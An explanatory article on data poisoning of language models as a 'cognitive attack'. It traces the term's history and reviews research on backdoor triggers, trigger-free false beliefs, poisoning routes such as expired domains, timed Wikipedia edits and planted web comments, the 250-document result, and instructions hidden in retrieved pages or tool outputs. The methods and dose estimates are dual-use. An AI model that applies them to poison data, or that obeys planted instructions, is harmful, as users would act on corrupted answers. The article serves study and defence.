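# AI Data Poisoning as a Cognitive Attack

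## What data poisoning is and why it is called a cognitive attack

Data poisoning means deliberately placing or altering data so that a machine-learning model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are vulnerable because they learn from enormous quantities of text that their developers did not write and could never read in full. A poisoned language model may still write clearly and answer nearly every question correctly, while giving the attacker's answer on one subject. Some security researchers would class this as a cognitive attack, meaning an attack through a computer that succeeds only if it changes people's behavior by manipulating how they see the world. The term dates from 2002, two decades before ChatGPT, and fits some cases of poisoning much better than others.

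### How an answer gets made

A chatbot that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France learned that answer from text. Its model began as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, software runs through a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. "The capital of France is" comes just before "Paris" on a great many web pages, so after enough adjustments the model completes the phrase the same way. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of text. Developers therefore collect pages from all over the public web, which gives anyone who can publish or edit a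 page that they later collect a way to influence what the model learns. Many developers also update a finished model with newly gathered text, a step called continual pretraining, which creates the same opportunity again.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the question about France, it might well continue with a question about Spain. Fine-tuning corrects this with a much smaller set of examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the target in supervised fine-tuning as a curated answer. Preference training, which usually follows, uses a ranking as its target. A judge sees two answers, perhaps a plain "Paris" and a rambling paragraph on French geography, and marks the better one. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the usual method, in which thousands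 of such comparisons train a separate reward model to predict what people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A shorter method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons. Both methods penalise the model for drifting far from an earlier version of itself, which protects its command of language but does not specifically make its answers more truthful.

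Real pipelines have more steps than this. The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented family of models, lists pretraining, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer texts, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The later steps are attractive to an attacker because they are small. The example answers and preference judgements may come from many people, as NIST points out, and any of them could supply bad ones. A company may also skip most of the work by downloading a model that somebody else has trained. It then inherits whatever went into that model, and has little means of knowing what that was without good provenance (a record of where the model and its data came from and who has changed them).

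When the user asks the question about France, training is over and the weights normally stay fixed, but the chatbot can still take in new material. In retrieval, the application fetches documents that seem relevant and gives them to the model along with the question. Through a tool interface, the model reads descriptions of outside programs, calls one and receives the result. For example, if the user also wants to know whether to take an umbrella to Paris, the model can call a weather service. Anyone who controls a retrieved page, a tool's description or a tool's output therefore controls part of what the model reads. This material can mislead by being false. It can also contain commands, which the model may follow because it receives data and instructions through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart.

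Tampering can enter through training text, fine-tuning data, and tools or retrieved documents. Bad training text and fine-tuning data change the model's weights, so every copy of the model carries the effect until somebody trains it away. There is no single faulty line to correct, as there might be in an ordinary program. A false retrieved document leaves the weights alone and changes only what the model reads for certain questions. If someone removes the document, the model answers "Paris" again. The effect can still outlast the document, because some applications save what a model has read in a lasting memory, and developers may train a later model on it.

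NIST calls the attacker capability behind data poisoning "training data control" and the ability to modify documents and web pages that a finished model will take in "resource control." On a strict reading, a doctored page in a retrieval library is therefore not data poisoning. It still belongs to the subject because in both cases the user gets a confident answer based on corrupted material and cannot see the difference.

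### With a trigger and without one

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a certain cue, the trigger, is present in the input. In NIST's example, adding a small square of white pixels to any picture makes a poisoned image classifier return the label the attacker chose. A harmless chatbot version would name Paris as the capital of France unless the question contained a certain unusual word, in which case it would name Berlin. Testers who do not know the word will find nothing wrong. The attacker needs the word to appear in somebody's question, but it has to be rare, or ordinary users would set off the behaviour by accident and complain.

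Trigger-free poisoning needs no cue, so the model tells everyone that the capital is Berlin, however they ask. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this by adding statements naming false capitals to the training text of eight language models and putting no special word in the later questions. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), a model asked to name the rubber object that hockey players hit answered "puck" before poisoning and "ball" afterwards, both to a direct question and in true-or-false form. Semantic poisoning is another name for much the same thing. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) contrasts it with backdoors because it needs no trigger and broadly shifts how the model treats a subject.

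Researchers often say that such a model has changed its belief. The word has a narrow technical sense here: a measured preference for one factual answer over a competing one, with no claim that the model has a mind. Tian and Rizoiu compute it by taking the average log probability per token that the model assigns to each answer, written L(Paris) and L(Berlin), and forming

r = exp L(Berlin) / (exp L(Paris) + exp L(Berlin)).

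If r is above one half, the model favours Berlin. Because r compares only two named candidates, it is not the probability that the model would write "Berlin" when free to write anything. A test of this kind, which asks about the altered fact itself, is called a direct probe. At 1,000 false statements per fact, the eight models favoured the false capital on 95.8 to 100 percent of direct probes. When the same models' yes-or-no answers guided a fixed rule for picking a capital from eight cards, picks of the false capital rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, so the direct-probe percentages do not measure the size of the damage.

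Those increases are measured against a matched control, a model given the same training with true statements in place of the false ones. Without a control, researchers could easily blame poisoning for harm that any extra training would do. Tian and Rizoiu found that training one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, on false capitals lowered its accuracy on a broad test of 14,042 questions by 4.39 percentage points. The control lost nearly as much, and the 0.31-point gap between the two was too small to distinguish from chance.

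Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token, given the tokens before it) ),

which amounts to the number of equally likely options the model was in effect choosing among at each step. Made-up round numbers show how it behaves. Let a model give each token of "The capital of France is Paris" a probability of one half. The perplexity is 2. Put "Berlin" at the end, give it a probability of one in a thousand, count six tokens, and the perplexity rises to about 5.6. Shuffle the words into nonsense, so that every token has a probability of one in a thousand, and it is 1,000. Now bury the one false word in a fluent passage of 200 tokens: the perplexity is about 2.06, against 2 for the true version. A filter that throws out high-perplexity text will catch the gibberish and let the false passage through.

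Researchers also use perplexity to check whether a model still handles ordinary text normally, but this check can miss large changes too. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) describes an attack that pushes a model's attitude towards chosen brands to opposite extremes without touching its training data. The attack raised perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text by only 0.06 percent.

### Error, hallucination and jailbreaking

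A wrong answer is not by itself evidence of poisoning, because language models produce many falsehoods without being attacked. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) describes the most common kind, usually called hallucination, as information that seems reasonable but is false, such as an invented reference. Other errors come from sources that were already wrong. NIST leaves inaccuracy of this kind out of its taxonomy because no adversary is involved.

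Data poisoning is deliberate, unlike ordinary error, but intent can't be determined from a model's weights. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, police announced that 183 people faced legal action, including 24 charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as 183 arrested arsonists. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the posts, and 15 of its 36 answers about the fires included claims of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The people who wrote the posts were presumably addressing other Facebook users. If a developer's software happened to collect the posts, the model would have learned misinformation by accident. Planting the same words for a model to learn would be data poisoning, even though the trained model would be the same. Identifying data poisoning therefore requires evidence of how the data got into the training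 set, as well as a bad answer.

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user tries to get around the restrictions on what a model will produce. Data poisoning usually deceives a user who is asking a legitimate question. The two attacks can overlap, because an attacker with access to training data can install a backdoor whose trigger works as a jailbreak on any request.

### From semantic attack to cognitive attack

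The idea of attacking a system through the meaning of its data comes from American military writing of the 1990s. Later authors usually credit Martin Libicki, then at the National Defense University in Washington, and his speculative paper *The Mesh and the Net* (Libicki, 1994). *What Is Information Warfare?* (Libicki, 1995) contains the clearest statement of the idea. It divides attacks on civilian computer systems into physical attacks, syntactic attacks, which affect how bits move, and semantic attacks, which affect the meaning of what a computer receives from elsewhere. Libicki wrote that systems fail and stop operating after a hacker's attack. A system under semantic attack keeps operating, and people perceive it as operating correctly, but it will "generate answers at variance with reality", and the attack fails if anyone notices.

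One of his examples is a nuclear power plant that monitors seismic activity and shuts down because someone has made its sensors falsely register an earthquake. Another is a loan server that monitors the world's financial transactions to rate how trustworthy institutions are, and rates a sham one as trustworthy after a burst of phony transactions. The example closest to a modern chatbot is a health server that polls physicians for case histories and continually recomputes how well drugs and treatments work. An attacker feeds it bad data to make one remedy look less effective or to invent claims for another. Researchers have since tested this kind of attack on medical language models.

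Libicki was not much worried. He filed semantic attack under "cyberwarfare", his heading for futuristic scenarios, and compared discussing it to Victorians discussing air-to-air combat. Few such servers existed in 1995, and he expected that enough thought would have gone into safeguards by the time they were common. The two safeguards he named were digital signatures and people who would check the incoming data and throw out fakes the machine had missed.

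Such systems now exist, but those two safeguards do not protect them as Libicki hoped. A digital signature shows who sent a statement, not whether it is true, and most web text used in pretraining is unsigned. Nobody can read 11 trillion tokens, and even a patient reader would miss well-written falsehoods because they don't look phony. In his chapter on hackers, Libicki recommends a third precaution, which is to treat everything that arrives from outside as data to interpret and never as code to run. Language models lack that separation because they take in both through a single channel.

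In 2000 the security specialist Bruce Schneier brought Libicki's scheme to a wider public in *The Third Wave of Network Attacks*, recasting its levels as successive waves: physical, then syntactic, then semantic. He based his argument on a hoax from a few weeks earlier. On 25 August 2000 a press-release service called Internet Wire received a forged e-mail that appeared to come from Emulex, a maker of computer hardware. It announced that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. Every computer involved worked as designed, but Internet Wire published the release without checking it, and several financial news services passed it on. Emulex shares fell from $113 to $43, and about $2.5 billion of market value disappeared, most of it for only a few hours. More than three million shares changed hands at the false price. The forger, a 23-year-old named Mark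 Jakob, had sold the stock short and made a profit.

Schneier, though, defined semantic attacks as those on "the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content", and he concluded that the remedy lay with people rather than mathematics. But in the same essay he also discussed fooling computers, which he thought was more serious because a program cannot look for corroboration as a person can. He noted that the people who lost the most in the Emulex case had preprogrammed sell orders. Their computers sold on the false price without anyone reading the press release.

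The phrase "cognitive attack" came out of the Semantic Hacking Project, which ran at Dartmouth College from 2001 to 2003. *Cognitive Hacking and the Value of Information* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2002) divided attacks on information systems into two classes. An autonomous attack happens entirely inside computers and networks, as when an intruder exploits a flaw in a web server and copies the credit card numbers stored on it. A cognitive attack manipulates users' perception of reality and cannot reach its goal "unless human users change their behaviors in some way". The paper's leading example was also Emulex. *Cognitive Hacking*, a longer paper by the same authors (2003), added that a cognitive attack may involve no corrupted hardware or software and no unauthorised access, so it fits poorly within the usual definition of computer security as protection against unauthorised disclosure,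 modification or withholding of information. Poisoned answers fall under what that paper called covert attacks, such as planted misinformation, as opposed to overt ones, such as website defacement, which readers spot at once.

They offered a small mathematical model of how a lie does its work, borrowed from the theory of gambling. A gambler stakes a fraction b of their money on each horse in a race. If a horse has probability p of winning and pays o dollars per dollar staked, the gambler's wealth grows over many races at the average rate

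W = the sum, over all horses, of p × log(b × o),

and the best policy is to stake on each horse a fraction equal to its probability of winning. An attacker who can change what the gambler takes those probabilities to be can therefore predict, and choose, the bet. Take two evenly matched horses, each paying two dollars for one. A gambler who knows the odds are even stakes half on each and stays level. Persuade that gambler that the first horse wins nine times in ten, and the stakes become 90 and 10 percent. The money is then multiplied by 1.8 when the first horse wins and by 0.2 when it loses, which works out in the long run at 0.6 per race, a loss of two fifths each time. In the Emulex case the two horses were the share price going up and the share price going down. Nothing in the formula requires the gambler to be human. A trading program following the same rule would lose the same money,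 and it is only the definition that brings a person in.

### Whose cognition

Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine, gets a fluent but poisoned answer and changes their treatment is the victim of both a semantic attack in Libicki's sense and a cognitive attack in the Dartmouth sense. The attack is semantic because the system seemed to work but gave a false answer, and cognitive because the person acted on that answer. If the person believes the answer but does nothing about it, it is still a semantic attack, but the cognitive attack has failed. An experiment that counts a model's false answers therefore measures semantic attack, and researchers would need evidence about people to show a cognitive attack.

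The definitions disagree completely about AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions through tools with little or no supervision. A purchasing agent might read false data about a supplier and place the order elsewhere, with nobody checking the data or the reasoning. For Libicki this is a standard case, much like his power plant and loan server. It does not meet Cybenko and colleagues' definition of a cognitive attack, because no user has changed their behaviour. The owner who continues to trust the agent is arguably deceived too, but carrying on as before is not a change in behaviour. Taken literally, their division would class the incident as autonomous, like the web server break-in, even though nobody has broken into anything. The preprogrammed sell orders in the Emulex hoax raise the same difficulty.

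In *Semantic Information Infrastructure Protection*, Thompson, one of the three inventors of the term, gives autonomous agents fed misinformation on the battlefield as a primary example of a semantic attack, but reserves "cognitive" for attacks specifically against a human user. Thompson and Guillory (2025), in *The history of the semantic hacking project*, say that Libicki's category covered decisions by a human, a software agent or an organisation, and that the Dartmouth group chose its new word to stress human interpretation. Some poisoning falls outside both terms. If tampering makes a model print obvious nonsense, people see at once that the system has failed, and NIST would call it an attack on availability.

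The "cognitive" in "cognitive attack" thus refers to the mind of the person who reads the answer. Many recent writers use the word more loosely. The subtitle of *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* refers to "cognitive hijacking" of the language model itself. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, calls attacks on an agent's long-term memory and knowledge bases "cognitive state traps". *Hacking Things That Think*, a 2024 talk at BSides Las Vegas, presented a catalogue of more than 350 cognitive vulnerabilities and techniques that people have applied to humans, AI systems and animals. By contrast, Schneier's *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security* (2026) is still concerned with human minds.

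The looser usage, which counts altering a model as a cognitive attack, has some merit. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, the DeepMind researchers note that language models are susceptible to some of the same framing and anchoring effects as people, so a defender might learn from the psychology of persuasion. But similar mistakes can have different causes, and calling a model's processing "cognitive" remains an analogy. The looser usage also makes every successful poisoning experiment a cognitive attack by definition, whether or not anybody believed the model's answer.

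## Poisoning the text used for pretraining

An attacker can easily put a sentence on a web page that a developer might collect. It is harder to get that sentence through the software that turns web pages into training data, and even then one sentence among trillions may have no effect. In most experiments, researchers skip the first two steps by putting bad text into a training set themselves, then measure what the model does afterwards.

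### From web page to training set

Collection starts with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies. Other software extracts the readable text and drops menus and code. Filters then discard pages that are very short, repetitive, full of symbols or in the wrong language. A classifier scores the rest for quality, and deduplication removes duplicates. Developers built these steps to clean the data rather than protect it from attackers, and none of them checks whether a statement is true. They therefore stop hostile text only when the text or the page it is on looks like junk.

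By 2023 researchers had published hundreds of papers on the damage an attacker could do by altering a training set, assuming that the attacker could alter it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They found that the data a developer downloads may differ from the data the dataset's maintainers looked at. Maintainers published many large collections of captioned pictures as lists of web addresses, because storing the pictures raised problems of cost, privacy and copyright. If a website's owner later let its domain name lapse, anybody could buy the name and serve a different picture from the same address. In 2023 an attacker could have gained control of 0.01 percent of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two well-known collections, for $60.

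Wikipedia is the more important case for language models. It forbids crawling of its live site and publishes regular snapshots instead. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot made during those minutes keeps the bad edit permanently. Because the snapshots ran on a predictable schedule, an attacker could have timed edits to appear in them. By a conservative estimate, an attacker could have modified 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia with such edits.

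*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much of a whole training set an attacker could poison through Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of the data for the OLMo models of the time, so poisoning 6.5 percent of it would poison just under 0.3 percent of the training set (the paper gives 0.27). This is why researchers came to treat 0.1 percent as a realistic share for an attacker to poison. In Dolma 3, the collection behind the newer Olmo 3 models, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067 percent of documents. The older figure counts tokens, so the two are not strictly comparable, but Wikipedia alone would no longer get an attacker anywhere near 0.1 percent.

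Carlini and colleagues reported their findings to the maintainers of ten datasets and proposed fixes. A maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so that a developer can tell if the file has changed. Wikipedia could take its snapshots in random order, or hold edits back until moderators have had time to undo the bad ones. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted hashes, but those of three other datasets released after the paper's first version did not. Hash checks also reject harmless changes, such as a resized picture, and by August 2022 some 183 million of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M had changed since its release. Hashes also don't protect against a page that was already false when the maintainer first saw it.

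The same researchers looked for signs that somebody had already bought expired domains to poison a dataset. In the two image datasets they checked, they found no attacker. The closest candidate was a domain speculator serving advertisements. They did not check text datasets.

### How much planted text survives

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route that requires neither buying a domain nor editing an encyclopedia: the comment sections under ordinary web pages. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that a planted comment ends up in a finished training set. It multiplies three probabilities:

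P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment reaches the extracted text) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages that supplies most of the text in open training sets, and found comment systems on 3.4 percent of them. They then replaced real comments in saved copies with planted ones and ran standard extraction software, which kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Of the pages carrying planted comments, 28.8 percent passed the rules on length, repetition and symbols. The language filter passed 40.4 percent of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of what remained, so about 5.5 percent passed all three stages. Deduplication of whole documents made no difference.

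The filters removed almost 95 percent of the pages with planted comments, but not because they detected anything hostile. Pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2 percent, and the difference was not significant. Using a language model to reword the planted comments over several rounds to get past the filters did not significantly improve survival either. Whether a comment survives seems to depend mostly on the page around it.

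Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But 0.13 percent is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so the comparison applies only to an attacker who tries every page in Common Crawl. The estimate also includes pages that require an account to comment. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429 accepted comments without one. Counting only pages of that kind would lower the estimate to about 0.03 percent, and spam protection that runs on a site's own server, which a saved copy doesn't show, would lower it further. However, an attacker can register accounts. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, and they tested one openly published set of filters, whereas the large AI companies keep theirs private.

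Some routes, such as advertising, fail altogether. The same team examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no advertiser's text in any of them, because the crawler doesn't run the page scripts that load it.

Some developers now clean web text by having a language model rewrite it in better English before they train on it. Graf and colleagues ran several kinds of poisoned page through such a rewrite. Random gibberish survived in 1.2 percent of documents, a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers in 6.7 percent, and claims that one company's product was better than another's in 65.3 percent. This difference is expected, because the rewrite is meant to improve the wording while keeping the meaning, including the meaning of false claims written in plain English.

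### Four goals at one token in a thousand

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They built models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (weights), and trained each from scratch on 100 billion tokens. That is about 5 percent of a full OLMo run, so the models were weaker than fully trained ones. Poison made up one token in every thousand and was scattered at random through the training set. The researchers then put each model through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization on clean data, which included examples of safe answers to harmful requests.

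The team pursued four goals in separate models and counted an effect as persistent if they could still measure it after all the clean training.

| Goal | Trigger needed? | Result after fine-tuning and preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100 percent of prompts containing the trigger |
| Repeat the private text in its prompt | Yes | Persisted; above 1 billion parameters it leaked more than a hand-written attack got from clean models |
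| Comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak) | Yes | Did not measurably persist |
| Prefer a chosen product or a false fact | No | Persisted for both products and facts |

Models poisoned with the jailbreak attack often became incoherent when given the trigger, but they gave no more unsafe answers than clean models. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which a backdoor installed by fine-tuning survived safety training. They suspect that their models were too weak to answer harmful requests coherently. If so, the jailbreak's failure is only weak evidence that it would fail on stronger models.

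The fourth goal needs no trigger and comes closest to a cognitive attack. The researchers chose 50 comparisons between competing products and 50 between facts. For the facts, they always promoted the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. They wrote 50 questions for each comparison, using 40 in training and 10 for testing. The attack succeeded on a test question if the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative. Poisoned models leaned consistently towards the attacker's choice in both categories. After all its clean training, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote to a user that Texas is slightly smaller than California, and gave made-up areas for both states to match.

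Zhang and colleagues show the size of this shift only in charts, but Graf and colleagues report figures from repeating the test with three of the same product pairs. They used smaller models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, models pretrained on clean data chose the favoured brand on 52 to 55 percent of test questions. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the training tokens raised that by 18.6 to 20.7 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data then removed most of the increase, especially in the bigger models. The remaining increase was 7.4 points at 65 million parameters and 2.6 points at 1.3 billion.

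A shift of two or three points, measured on three pairs of brands, is hard to tell from noise. When the planted text was plain prose without question-and-answer labels, there was almost no shift after fine-tuning: 0.1 points at 709 million parameters and minus 0.3 at 1.3 billion. This seems at odds with the persistence that Zhang and colleagues saw in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and different amounts of pretraining, and neither isolated the cause of the discrepancy. Poison planted in pretraining readily changes which answer a raw model prefers, but how much of that change reaches the user depends heavily on the training that follows.

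Zhang and colleagues also looked for the smallest share of poisoned tokens that works, but only for the attack that makes a model produce gibberish. That attack persisted at 0.001 percent of tokens, a hundredth of the share they usually used. They did not test smaller shares for false beliefs, so the figure does not show how much is needed to poison a model in general, though people sometimes quote it that way.

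### Where the figure of 250 documents comes from

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so a given share of poisoned data was always the same amount, and they couldn't have told which of the two mattered. In practice, developers train bigger models on more text, so an attacker would need more poison for a bigger model if the share matters, but not if the amount does.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this in what was then the largest experiment of its kind. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of computing power,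 and additional models of the two smaller sizes were trained on half and double that amount. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the text, and trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, for 72 models in all.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, it worked about equally well at every model size, although the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter one. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smaller model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the larger model's.

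They then resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, this time using poisoned text to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent. After the same number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well whatever the share. However, each poisoned example had less effect when many were packed into the same batch (the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its weights). The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, however many examples contribute to each. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

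The 250 documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger, a detail often missing from the widespread coverage of the result. Souly and colleagues chose this goal because they could measure it during pretraining. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, and in the successful runs it rose by more than 200. A fluent falsehood barely affects perplexity, so this test would not have detected a model that had learned to call Berlin the capital of France. The result therefore does not show how many documents it takes to make a model state a falsehood fluently. They acknowledge that they also did not test whether the gibberish survives fine-tuning.

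Graf and colleagues have already applied the 250-document figure outside its original setting. They combine it with their own estimate of survival to calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages to get 250 poisoned ones into a training set. But the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. At a little over one token per word, 250 such comments contain perhaps 12,000 tokens, about a thirty-fifth of the original total. The documents also contained gibberish, and Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removes almost all of it. Their calculation is a fair illustration of how inclusion rates translate into effort, but it does not estimate what it would take to plant a false belief.

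### Count or share

The results of Zhang and colleagues and of Souly and colleagues look wildly different when set side by side. In the largest models of the second team,

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens,

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016 percent.

In the first team's models,

0.1 percent × 100 billion tokens = 100 million tokens.

The older experiment used about 240 times as many poisoned tokens, or about 600 times as large a share, but that does not mean poisoning is hundreds of times easier than people had thought. One team measured gibberish before any fine-tuning, while the other measured four behaviours after fine-tuning and preference training. For three of those behaviours, the researchers simply chose a dose of 0.1 percent, and a smaller one might have worked as well. The 100 million tokens for false beliefs also had to cover many claims at once. Spread evenly over 50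 or 100 comparisons, they come to one or two million tokens each, which is only a few times the 420,000 used to teach a single behaviour. A rise in perplexity cannot be converted into a change in which of two answers a model prefers, so the experiments cannot be ranked on a common scale.

There is a reason to think that a fixed count might suffice for a backdoor but not for a false belief. A model in pretraining learns, very roughly, to match the frequencies in its text. Suppose that a phrase is followed by the attacker's word n times in the training data and by the true word m times. An idealised model would then give the attacker's word a probability of

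n / (n + m).

Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so for a backdoor m is zero and the probability is 1, however much clean text the developer adds. For a well-known fact, clean text does contain competing true statements. If there are 250 false statements and 250 true ones, the false answer has a probability of one half. If the training set and the true statements grow twentyfold while the false statements stay at 250, that probability falls to 250 out of 5,250, or less than 5 percent. On this argument, a false belief depends on the share of false statements among those about the subject, not in the whole training set. Obscure subjects, with little written about them on the web, would be the most exposed. Real models do not simply count, so this argument gives reason to doubt that the result extends to beliefs but doesn't refute it.

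No published experiment has tested the point directly by pretraining models of several sizes with a fixed number of fluent false statements. Tian and Rizoiu used fixed numbers, and *Layer of Truth* varied the share, but both further trained finished models. The closest evidence comes from Graf and colleagues, who held the share constant across model sizes and gave each model about 40 tokens of text per parameter. A model about ten times larger than another, at a tenth of the share, was therefore trained on roughly the same amount of poison, so such pairs can be compared.

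| Model size | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |

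Straight after pretraining, the models in two of the three pairs show nearly the same bias despite a tenfold difference in the share of poisoned text, and those in the third are fairly close. This suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. But the models also differ in size, and larger models may learn better from few examples, which could hide a real effect of dilution. Moreover, little text on the web discusses which of two car makers offers the more comfortable ride, so the poisoned claim is more like a trigger than like a well-documented fact such as the capital of France. After fine-tuning, the similarity within pairs disappears, and the larger model keeps less of the bias in every pair.

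More complicated behaviour seems to need more than 250 poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent carry out an attacker's command when it met a trigger, but 250 documents had no effect in single runs at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The attack did work when poisoned text made up 0.1 percent of the training data, and it worked better in larger models. The researchers trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens in that part of the study, so the result shows that larger models were more susceptible to the same amount of poisoned text. Like the 2024 experiment, it can't show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data.

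Fine-tuning experiments take less compute, so researchers can vary more things at once. Souly and colleagues found that increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected a backdoor installed during fine-tuning. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports more mixed results from training models to answer in German when a certain cue was present, a harmless test behaviour. With 500 poisoned examples, roughly the minimum for one of the models, adding clean data weakened the effect once a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500, each run's best success rate stayed between 42 and 62 percent whether the clean examples were few or numbered 400,000. Clean data could even help the attack, apparently by showing the model when not to speak German. Without clean data, another model took about 50,000 poisoned examples to learn to use German only with the cue,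 but 2,500 mixed with 97,500 clean ones gave a success rate of 92 percent in a single run. So "near-constant" may describe doses well above the minimum, while close to it the poisoned share of the data and the batch size can both matter.

For one kind of harm the share is clearly the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, ignored backdoors and asked how much worse a model becomes at ordinary text when some of its training data is corrupt. They compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on the same clean text and found that the relative increase, Δ, followed a power law,

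Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the data. The value of a was not a whole number, and this surprised them for the following reason. A clean model sits at the bottom of a valley, at the weights that make its error on clean text as small as possible. A small amount of poison should move the weights by a distance proportional to ε. Near the bottom of a smooth valley the ground rises with the square of the distance, so the damage should grow as ε², and halving the poison should cut the damage to a quarter.

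To explain this, Halder and colleagues propose that some of what a model needs to learn occurs only in rare, extreme examples. Limiting the influence of such examples keeps poison out but also loses some of that information. They prove that the best compromise shifts with the amount of poison in a way that can produce fractional powers, but they offer this as a hypothesis for real language models. They also found that both C and a changed during training and were larger in bigger models at a comparable stage of training, so even here the share alone does not determine the damage.

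None of these experiments pretrained a model larger than 13 billion parameters. If 250 poisoned documents were still enough for a training set of 11 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.000004 percent of it, about one token in 26 million. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as models grow, since a larger training set offers more places to plant the same few documents. The trend from 600 million to 13 billion parameters supports them for attacks that make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. For false statements in ordinary prose, the only published figures across several model sizes stop at 1.3 billion parameters, and in that range, larger models lost more of the bias after fine-tuning.

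## Tampering with fine-tuning data, feedback and shared models

When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean data, most of the bias planted in pretraining disappeared. But an attacker can also add bias through fine-tuning data, and this takes far less text than poisoning pretraining. In two studies from 2026, ten altered examples among about a thousand changed what models wrote on a chosen subject, while the models' scores on general tests barely fell.

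### Why a few examples go so far

A pretrained model could follow a question about a politician with praise, abuse or a list of dates, because its training text contained all three. Fine-tuning doesn't have to teach it any of them. It only has to make one much more probable than the others. In supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers, which researchers often call instruction tuning, software shows the model a question with a target answer and adjusts the weights to reduce

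loss = − the sum, over the tokens of the answer, of log p(token, given the question and the answer so far).

Fine-tuning usually leaves the question's tokens out of the loss, so it adjusts only how the model answers. It also tends to go through the whole dataset several times.

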